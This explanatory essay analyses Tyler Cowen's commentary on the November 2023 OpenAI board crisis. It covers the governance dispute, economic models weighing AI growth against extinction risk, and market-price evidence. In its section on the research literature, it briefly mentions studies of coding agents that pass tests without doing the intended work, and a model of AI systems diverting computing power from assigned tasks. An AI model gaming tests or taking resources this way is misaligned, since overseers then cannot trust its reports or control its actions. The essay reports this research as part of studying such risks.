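# Tyler Cowen and Marginal Revolution on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

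## The five days at OpenAI, and who Tyler Cowen is

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The American economist Tyler Cowen wrote a column about the crisis for Bloomberg Opinion the day after the firing, and several posts on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In May 2024 he wrote another column declaring the AI safety movement dead, meaning the people and organisations who argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that governments or companies should slow or constrain it.

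Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University. He and his colleague Alex Tabarrok started Marginal Revolution in 2003, and he posts there every day. Many of his posts consist of a link, a quotation and a line or two of his own, so readers cannot always tell how far he agrees with what he shares. His Bloomberg columns from those years argue at more length. He comes to AI from the study of economic growth. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011) he argued that innovation in the United States had slowed, and in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that sustained growth should rank close to first among public goals. He had interviewed Altman on his podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*, in 2019, and did so again in 2025.

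Some terms used that week had only recently reached the newspapers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good; some work on global poverty or animal welfare, and others prioritize risks from AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the leading companies carried on. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it, signed this "pause letter".

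### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. The founders soon found that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and in 2019 they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn a capped return from it, and each signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if that meant losing their stake. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first round of investors at 100 times their investment, with everything above it going to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict.

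By late 2023 there were more layers. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post from a Columbia law blog, describes a partnership with a reported worth of $80 billion to $90 billion, which the nonprofit's board governed, and below it a further company in which the partnership held the majority and Microsoft a minority. Microsoft was by far the largest backer, with a pledge of as much as $13 billion. It had no seat on the board. Confino (2023), writing in Fortune three days after the firing, pointed out that Microsoft and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not tell OpenAI what to do, because the directors answered to no shareholders at all. (OpenAI replaced this structure in 2025.)

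Six people sat on the nonprofit board. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, was its chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere and held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman. They had a majority only because three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023. Four votes would not have been enough on a board of nine.

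Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to the movement, as OpenAI (2021) mentioned when announcing her appointment. Open Philanthropy had gained a board seat by supporting OpenAI when it was purely a nonprofit. That seat later went to Toner, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Tasha McCauley*. McCauley was still a trustee of the charity Effective Ventures UK during the crisis. She served from 2021 until early 2024, according to the charity's notice *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*. *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* lists the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours among the projects Effective Ventures hosted. D'Angelo had never explicitly identified with the movement, according to the same Astral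 Codex Ten passage. Sutskever held his seat as a founding scientist.

### From the firing to the return

The board told Altman of its decision in a video call on the Friday, around midday in California, and published it within the hour. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave was that the directors had concluded he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered them in doing their job. They gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and several senior researchers resigned too.

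Investors and managers spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. Altman came to the company's offices on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the directors replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. They also approached OpenAI's rival Anthropic about a merger, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research unit at Microsoft, open to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. The announcement came around midnight in California, so reports date it to either Sunday or Monday.

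On Monday 20 November, a letter to the board circulated among OpenAI staff. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report, puts the count at 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) by the end of the day. Another count from that day was 745, and Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus* gave 700 of roughly 770, citing the New York Times. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that all the signatures came from employees, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Sutskever, one of the directors, signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

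The signatories also wrote that when executives warned the directors they were about to destroy the company, the directors answered that this would be consistent with the mission. People have repeated this accusation ever since. Sutskever confirmed the exchange under oath in October 2025, in testimony posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He attributed the remark to Toner and recalled her putting it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that moment his own answer was "definitely 'No'".

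The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, and OpenAI announced it overnight. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman returned with him, but neither regained his seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. When it ended in March 2024, he rejoined the board along with three new directors from outside the company.

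### Why the board acted

The directors explained very little that week, so commentators had to guess at their reasons. Most of the evidence about those reasons came later, from a law firm's review in 2024, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, and sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

Early accounts emphasised a quarrel over a paper Toner had published with colleagues in October 2023, which criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. Within weeks, however, he voted with her to remove Altman. The quarrel may well have soured relations between Altman and Toner, but it does not explain Sutskever's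 vote, which the other three needed for a majority. In the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer traced connections from Toner through Open Philanthropy to the family of Anthropic's founders. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, and nothing in his answers suggests that she acted on Anthropic's behalf.

Complaints from Altman's own executives mattered more. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, at their request. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email, and he kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He testified at the trial that he and Murati had talked "for a long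 time" about removing Altman, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

The memo is weakest in its reliance on Murati, who supplied most or all of its screenshots. Sutskever repeated a story that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard it from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had not learned facts that changed his view. Murati herself testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and after the firing she pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej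 Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The two directors with ties to effective altruism gave similar accounts at the trial. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" and no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, on Slashdot, gives her longer list, which covers Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes and the concerns that two of his senior managers had raised. McCauley said that the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them, and she described "repeated crisis events" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman answered that there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).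 The jury did not have to choose between these accounts, because it found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had brought his claims too late.

As part of his return, Altman accepted an inquiry into the firing, the only formal one held. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately given its reasons and that the cause was a breakdown of trust. They found that the directors had acted within their powers but in haste, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Sutskever also later testified that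 the process was rushed, because the board was inexperienced.

The review warrants caution because OpenAI released only the summary, and the New Yorker's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, found that the lawyers had produced no written report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, reads their article as showing that the investigators kept to narrow questions of possible criminality and looked for a way to acquit Altman. His reading is hostile, but Toner and McCauley were plainly dissatisfied too. When the review ended, they wrote, "Deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable," in a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024).

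In the column he published the day after Altman's firing, Cowen began by treating safety as a cause. The WilmerHale lawyers concluded that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or the pace of development. Shear, who took over as chief executive two days after the firing, also denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

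But several things Altman allegedly concealed or misstated concerned safety. Farrow and Marantz report that he briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of a model in India before a required safety review was complete. McCauley learned of the release from an employee as she left the meeting. In May 2024 Toner said publicly that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Part of Sutskever's memo dealt with whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the company's deployment safety board, although he conceded under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through that board. The directors also had no notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Zilis, who was still a director then and now works for one of Musk's companies, testified that the board "voiced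 extreme concern" about that.

Concern about safety also gave the directors a reason to care so much about candour. Their job was to check that a company trying to build AGI was keeping to its mission, and they depended on the chief executive for most of what they knew. McCauley testified that she doubted the board's ability to oversee the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever testified that behaviour like Altman's did not help a company reach any ambitious aim, and he counted building AGI safely among such aims. Cowen's premise therefore holds in a weak form, since worries about safety made the board's distrust more serious and supplied some of the examples. There is little evidence for a stronger version, in which the directors fired Altman because he wanted to move fast and they wanted to slow him down.

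## The column published the day after the firing

Bloomberg published Cowen's column *Sam Altman’s Ouster and the AI Safety Debate* (2023) at 1:32 p.m. UTC on Saturday 18 November, about seventeen hours after OpenAI announced the firing. The first sentence cites Bloomberg News and links Altman's removal to worries about AI safety, but the column doesn't mention Altman or OpenAI again. The investment site Advisor Perspectives and the Bangkok Post (2023) reprinted the full text, and the Bangkok Post ran it with a photograph of Altman. Most readers will have taken it for a comment on the crisis.

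Cowen had finished the column before the crisis began. In *My summary views on AI existential risk*, the Marginal Revolution post that linked to it, he said that it was written and edited before "all that stuff happened at Open AI". His only other comment there on the events was that he hoped for "a good resolution" of the corporate issues. Someone must therefore have added the column's reference to the ouster later, but neither the column nor the post identifies who. An editor wanting to tie the piece to the day's news seems most likely, since the sentence relies on the newsroom's reporting, but that is a guess. The column is poor evidence of what Cowen thought about the board, though it does set out his views on the fear of AI catastrophe.

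He responded to that fear by arguing that AI is "no more dangerous than the many other existential risks facing humanity", such as supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war. He contrasted himself with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects machines smarter than humans to wipe them out, and with the people who wanted a six-month pause. He wrote that the printing press and electricity had also been misused, and that slowing down either would have been a mistake. He was optimistic that engineers could align AI systems, meaning make them act in line with human interests. But he objected mainly to how the pessimists framed their questions.

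### Growth against the risk of extinction

As Cowen described them, the pessimists first ask for the probability of extinction, then argue that any chance above zero should make humanity very cautious. One way to respond is to weigh the risk against the economic gains. Cowen mentioned that a Stanford economist had recently done so, adding, "You still end up pretty scared." He didn't name the economist, but he probably meant Charles Jones, whose *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) came out as a working paper that month, following a September draft.

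Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption per person at a rate *g* each year but carries a yearly probability *δ* of ending the human race. Society chooses how long to run it. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. The value goes up as people get richer: an extra dollar matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. At some point, then, society should switch the AI off.

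Suppose *g* is 10 per cent, five times the usual American growth rate, and *δ* is 1 per cent. The AI should run until *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a cumulative extinction risk of one in three. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which caps the wellbeing that consumption can bring, the AI runs for only four and a half years, consumption rises by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If *δ* is 2 per cent, society should never switch the AI on under either assumption, because *v* starts at 6, and 6 times 2 per cent is more than 10 per cent.

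Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", so readers can't use his paper to judge how worried to be. But the paper has an important result, which is that raising the risk from 1 to 2 per cent can change the best policy from forty years of AI to none. The findings surprised Jones, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

Jones also uses a second model to work out the largest extinction risk society should accept in a single gamble on AI. With risk aversion of 2, the limit is 4.9 per cent if AI brings 10 per cent growth, and only 7.1 per cent if it brings infinite consumption overnight. If fast growth comes with a halving of the death rate, however, the limit rises to 29 per cent. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, and that people do not tire of them as they tire of goods. Cowen's first objection to the pessimists is similar,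 since he expected AI to make up for its dangers by reducing others.

### Whether AI adds to the total risk

Cowen thought AI "more likely to lower than to raise net existential risks". He reasoned that humanity needs better science to limit the risks it already faces, and that strong AI would improve science. AI might help terrorists make a bioweapon, but the internet had already made that a serious worry, and AI could also help researchers develop defences and cures.

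If Cowen is right, Jones's dilemma disappears, because AI makes humanity safer as well as richer. But his claim depends on how the risk from AI compares with the risks it would remove, so he cannot use it to avoid estimating the risk from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. On that estimate, AI would have to remove ten percentage points of risk from other sources to leave humanity no less safe overall. Asteroids and supervolcanoes cannot account for that much, because humans have lived with both for some 300,000 years and the danger in any one century must therefore be small. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics might, but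 AI could make either of those more likely as well as less. Cowen's claim is much easier to accept for someone who puts the risk from AI at a tenth of one per cent.

Cowen admitted that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers the total. He chose "a world with more intelligence and science rather than less".

He also counted the danger that China or another hostile power would get very powerful AI before the United States, which he called "not quite existential but worth avoiding". He had pressed this point harder in a Marginal Revolution post of March 2023, which The Free Press reprinted as Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He wrote that waiting would only bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no hope of international cooperation when governments could not even make the UN work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered that post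 almost line by line, objected that this attitude would only make the race faster and less safe, and that a good reason to race is not evidence about how the race will end. Using figures he did not endorse, he argued that if the chance of everyone dying is 50 per cent when America builds the AI and 75 per cent when China does, America may have to go ahead, but it should not pretend that the 50 per cent is close to zero.

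### Radical agnosticism and the question at the margin

The March post also explains Cowen's impatience with p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He wrote that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, just as nobody in Gutenberg's time could foresee what the printing press would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including extinction. He also distrusted long arguments on the subject, because he thought people become more pessimistic the longer they talk, since destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together.

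Mowshowitz replied that doom is not a specific scenario. If people build something that is smarter and faster than they are, can copy itself and has goals, he expects it to take control of the future somehow. He thinks most of the ways this could happen end badly for humans, and that he does not need to know which one will occur. Someone who watched early humans master fire could have guessed that they would come to dominate the other animals without foreseeing the details. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy" because not knowing what will happen is no reason to assume that it will be fine.

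Mowshowitz and Alexander are right about the logic. Many unlikely scenarios can add up to a likely outcome, and Cowen did not apply his agnosticism to his own forecast that the good from AI will "considerably outweigh the bad". But Mowshowitz also relies on the premise that control passes by default to whatever is most intelligent, which the story about fire does not establish. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every earlier technology, and even about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but they disagreed about whether machines more intelligent than people would still be tools.

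Cowen expected readers to ask whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered that staying put was not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. Mowshowitz said that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on airplane safety first.

By November this had become advice to think at the margin. Cowen proposed asking, "We're not going to stop AI, so what should we do?" instead of estimating p(doom). His answer was to make AI better, safer and more likely to lower other risks. Mowshowitz had already accepted part of the premise. He had no hope of preventing GPT-5, though he thought governments and companies might still coordinate. Cowen was also right that p(doom) estimates lack a firm basis. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, there is no standard method for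 calculating p(doom), and each figure reflects one person's judgement.

Even so, deciding how much more to spend on safety, or how much longer to delay a release, requires an estimate of the risk. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of average consumption, while removing a 0.001 per cent risk is worth $100. Jones later studied the spending question himself, and his lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists the paper "How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?"

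OpenAI's directors also faced a marginal decision on 17 November. Although they could not stop AI, they could decide who ran one of the leading companies. Cowen does not discuss in his column how they should have made that choice.

### The missing literature

Cowen also complained that the pessimists, unlike climate scientists, had no "extensive body of peer-reviewed research". He wrote that in another context people might call this pseudo-science. He had a point in November 2023, because much of the argument had taken place in books, blog posts and the online forum LessWrong, and Jones's study had not yet been peer reviewed.

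Economics journals have since published work on existential risk from AI. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, and *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec 2024) appeared in another economics journal. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) surveys a literature that now includes theories of how AI systems evolve under natural selection, studies of coding agents that score well on tests without doing the intended work, and models of the trade-off between speed and safety. It also cites work older than Cowen's column, including a 2020 paper in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out conditions under which a machine that optimises an incomplete measure of what people want leaves them worse off.

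Most of this research concerns how AI could go wrong and how to trade risks against benefits. Jones had to assume his probabilities of extinction, and none of these works measures that probability the way climate scientists estimate warming from carbon dioxide. The research makes the charge that there is "very little confirmed research" much weaker, but nobody has confirmed a p(doom) or Cowen's view that AI lowers the total risk, for which he cited no research.

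### What market prices can reveal

The column added an argument from financial markets that Cowen had not made in his March post. He wrote that the risk of doom "does not show up in market prices" and that risk premiums, the extra returns investors demand for holding risky assets, were not especially high. Someone who expected AI to end the world could probably profit at some point before then by betting on volatility and against the stock market, but few experienced traders were willing to do so.

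A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, but if extinction comes suddenly, there is nobody to buy from and nothing to spend the profit on. In standard theory, the price of an asset is its expected payoff, weighted by how much investors will value money when the payoff arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that this weight is zero after extinction. An asset that paid out only then would be worth nothing today, however probable extinction was. Cowen allowed for this by specifying an intermediate period, but that turns the trade into a bet that other investors will panic well before the end, and a pessimist need not expect them to. If AI companies make huge profits first, the short seller may also go bankrupt while waiting.

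Interest rates offer a better test. Chow and colleagues start from the fact that people save less if they expect to be dead, and also if they expect to be much richer. Borrowers then have to offer them more, so real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, go up. The paper dates from 1 November 2023 and Cowen is among the people the authors thank for conversations about it, but he did not use this version of the argument in the column. In its simplest form, with the risk of extinction written separately, it is

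*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ* + *h*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *σ* is their willingness to shift consumption between years, and *h* is the yearly probability of extinction.

If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10 per cent, spread evenly, humanity survives the decade with probability 0.9. Then (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9, and *h* is about 1.05 per cent a year. If impatience and growth are both 1 per cent and *σ* is 1, the real interest rate is 2 per cent without the risk and about 3.05 per cent with it.

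In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. Long-term rates had risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, and he thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation were probably responsible. Nobody could tell from these figures whether investors had allowed for a 10 per cent risk of extinction, which would add only about one point. More extreme beliefs would stand out. A 50 per cent chance of extinction within ten years would add almost seven points, and if investors expected growth of 30 per cent a year, the real rate in the same example would be 31 per cent. Cowen's market test is therefore evidence against Yudkowsky's view, at least for those who trust traders to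 understand the subject, but very weak evidence against the view of the median researcher in the 2022 survey. The traders may also be wrong, as Chow and colleagues acknowledged when they first made the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Later research has made interest rates harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields should have risen if a release made investors expect either catastrophe or an economic boom. Instead they fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus predicting an earlier date for general AI. In a simple model, this would mean that the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage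 points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (either extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points.

The Marginal Revolution post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quotes the abstract of an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper and answers the title question with "No". The July 2026 version of the paper comes closer to a yes. Because the releases move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI, Andrews and Farboodi infer that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they cannot tell which beliefs changed. For instance, good news about AI might make government debt look safer by improving the public finances.

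Economists disagree about whether an AI boom would raise interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) built a model in which rates rise substantially before the technology arrives. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model he built a year later, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) describes a simpler objection from Nicholas Decker: if AI greatly improves the quality of goods, a dollar will buy more satisfaction later, so people should save more now. These arguments for lower rates apply more to a boom than to a risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues had already considered the effect of new goods and concluded that a risk of extinction would raise rates regardless.

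Even if investors did price the risk, they might not reduce it. In Pinter's model, AI systems that divert computing power from their assigned work make an economy-wide loss more likely. Investors allow for that loss, but each takes its probability as given, so together they can build too much AI capacity.

Cowen's final piece of evidence was that pessimists almost always said no when he asked whether they had adjusted their portfolios to fit their beliefs. He concluded that they were too sensible to run their lives on such probabilities. But someone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent has little to adjust. Borrowing to spend early would gain her about one percentage point a year, and a bank's margin could easily cancel that gain. If she also fears losing her income to AI, she may do better to buy AI shares than to bet against the market. In the model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), investors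 pay extra for such shares as insurance against being displaced. If that upheaval has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares in the model cost twice as much as others relative to their dividends. Adding a risk of extinction shrinks the premium.

People's choice of career is probably a better measure of their conviction than their investments. Halperin observed that people in San Francisco who expect transformative AI soon are committing their careers and tens of billions of dollars to that belief. Cowen wrote that the best of the pessimists were "working to make AI safer", and he wanted others to encourage them.

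## Who controlled OpenAI: the blog posts, nonprofit governance and effective altruism

Cowen's most direct response to the crisis was a post in which he wrote little more than the title. Marginal Revolution's *Solving for the equilibrium* (2023) reproduces the start of Satya Nadella's message of 20 November, in which Nadella affirmed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to "getting to know Emmett". The embedded text ends there, before the news that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft. Below it, Cowen linked to a message from Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim chief executive. This was probably the message reproduced on New Savanna (2023), a blog by one of Cowen's readers, in which Shear said he had accepted the job after reflecting "for just a few hours".

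In economics, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. To solve for it, one asks what each player wants and can do, and works out where that leads. Cowen often uses the phrase as an exercise for his readers, and this time he gave no answer. He may have thought Nadella had announced the equilibrium, or had only made the latest move towards it.

### Why the board's power was worth so little

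The directors had a strong formal position, and the investors had no say over them. *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine as saying of the investors, "But they have the money". Levine asked what the point of controlling OpenAI would be if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft.

Besides money, Microsoft had a perpetual licence to everything OpenAI developed short of AGI, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson pointed out in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, written within hours of Nadella's announcement. The licence covered the source code and the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for its computing power. If Microsoft had hired the staff, it could have carried on most of OpenAI's work without asking the board. The directors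 could still withhold the value of the employees' shares and ChatGPT, which already had more than 100 million weekly users.

That week, the staff were about to get the chance to sell some of those shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, according to Levine in *OpenAI*, but the firing derailed the sale. At that price, a 0.01 per cent stake was worth $8.6 million.

The employees therefore had three possible futures. If Shear stayed, they would work under someone who had called for AI development to slow down, and their shares would be worth much less. If they moved to Microsoft, they could continue the work but would leave behind shares in an empty company. If Altman came back, they could keep both the work and the shares. An employee who quit alone would have hurt herself more than the board, so the staff had to act together. The letter made that easier because each person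 could see how many others had signed, and Microsoft's job offer made their threat to leave believable.

Other investors would have lost almost all of their investment in a move to Microsoft, and Thrive Capital led them in pressing for Altman's return. Nadella said on Bloomberg Television that he would not oppose it. Microsoft owned part of OpenAI and used its technology in many products, so it had good reasons to want the company to survive.

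This is why the outcome Nadella announced did not last. The staff and the other investors preferred Altman's return, and Microsoft could accept it. But the announcement changed what would happen if the directors refused to reinstate him, and once they believed the threat, nobody had to carry it out. Thompson, who thought the move was more or less settled, wrote that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0". Altman was back at OpenAI two days later.

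The directors could still have refused and kept the empty company. Levine thought this might even have been their duty, since the mission was to build AGI only if it was safe. If it was not, he wrote, "you delete the code and burn down the building." He did not find the remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission absurd, though he guessed that the staff were more likely than the board to be right about the facts. But competitors would "gleefully hire the staff". The right to destroy OpenAI was valuable only if the work also stopped, and at Microsoft it would have continued without any nonprofit board.

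The directors could not prevent Altman's return as chief executive, but they still had some bargaining power, because only they could end the crisis quickly and lawfully. In return for agreeing to reinstate him, they got an investigation, a seat for D'Angelo and a board without Altman, at least until March 2024. Ezra Klein's conclusion that when the board tried to use its power, "it turned out they couldn't," is therefore a little too strong (podcast conversation quoted by New Savanna, 2023).

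### What Cowen shared about firms and boards

Cowen linked to the economic theory behind this analysis but did not set out the analysis himself. His Marginal Revolution links for Monday 20 November include a 1990 paper by Oliver Hart and John Moore on property rights and the theory of the firm, which he called "still relevant". A link to work by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole appears next to it. He did not mention OpenAI with either link, but the timing suggests he had it in mind.

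Hart and Moore start from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. Whoever owns an asset decides what the contract leaves open, and can stop other people from using the asset. Ownership therefore gives the owner power over people who need the asset for their work, but much less if they can find the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the code and the models, but Microsoft had a licence to them and owned the computers, so the directors could not cut off the staff's access.

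Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to the person with the information. OpenAI's directors had formal authority over Altman, and their complaint about his candour was partly that he had kept real authority for himself.

Cowen had raised nonprofits more openly at the weekend. Marginal Revolution's *What do we know about non-profit boards?* (2023) consists of a quotation and two links. The quotation describes the governance of nonprofits as "generally abysmal, worse than that of for-profit corporations", and their directors as ill-informed, quarrelsome and dominated by the chief executive. Cowen did not name OpenAI here either, but most readers that weekend probably made the connection.

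The words come from Dent (2014), *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders*, which is mainly about business corporations. Some legal scholars want to protect corporate directors from shareholders so that they can plan for the long term. Dent, a law professor, tests this idea on nonprofits, whose directors have no shareholders and usually choose their own successors. If the scholars were right, these boards should manage especially well. Dent finds that directors often do not know what their job is, and that chief executives confide in a few of them and leave the others uninformed. He writes that chief executives have as much say in choosing the board as it has in choosing them. His evidence is mainly the opinions of nonprofit experts, and he does not measure how similar organisations perform under different kinds of board.

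Some of this fits OpenAI, whose directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT. But Dent's typical board approves whatever the chief executive proposes, while OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Dent's preferred remedy, stronger shareholders, would not have helped the directors do their job either, because the investors wanted Altman to stay in November 2023.

Holden Karnofsky, who held Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board before Toner, gives a description that fits better. In his Cold Takes post *Nonprofit boards are weird*, he writes that directors can fire the chief executive but spend only a few hours a year on the role, know little about the organisation and are often unsure what each of them is responsible for. He thinks this applies to for-profit boards too, which makes it harder to blame the nonprofit form alone.

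Cowen's posts from those days contain little else. On the Sunday he linked to a commentary on effective altruism by the writer Brian Chau and confirmed that Chau had represented his remarks accurately, but did not repeat them. His colleague Tabarrok wrote at length on the Monday about digital public goods in India. The following Saturday, Cowen linked to a piece on "AGI and excess backwards induction" and added that schools should teach people when to use backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of a game to its beginning. He also linked to speculation about Q*, an OpenAI model that had reportedly alarmed some of the company's researchers. Marginal Revolution has nothing else about the board from 25 to 28 November, and the Bloomberg column Cowen shared in those days was about AI and real estate.

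### What Cowen wrote about effective altruism

Cowen returned to OpenAI's structure in his May 2024 column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He declares the AI safety movement dead, then gives a short history. He writes that effective altruists made AI safety a top priority in the mid-2000s because they feared that advanced models "could vanquish us all" or cause chaos. In his account, Anthropic and OpenAI then set up "complicated board structures, with non-profit elements in the mix", to keep themselves from producing dangerous systems. In the next sentence he moves on to the pause letter.

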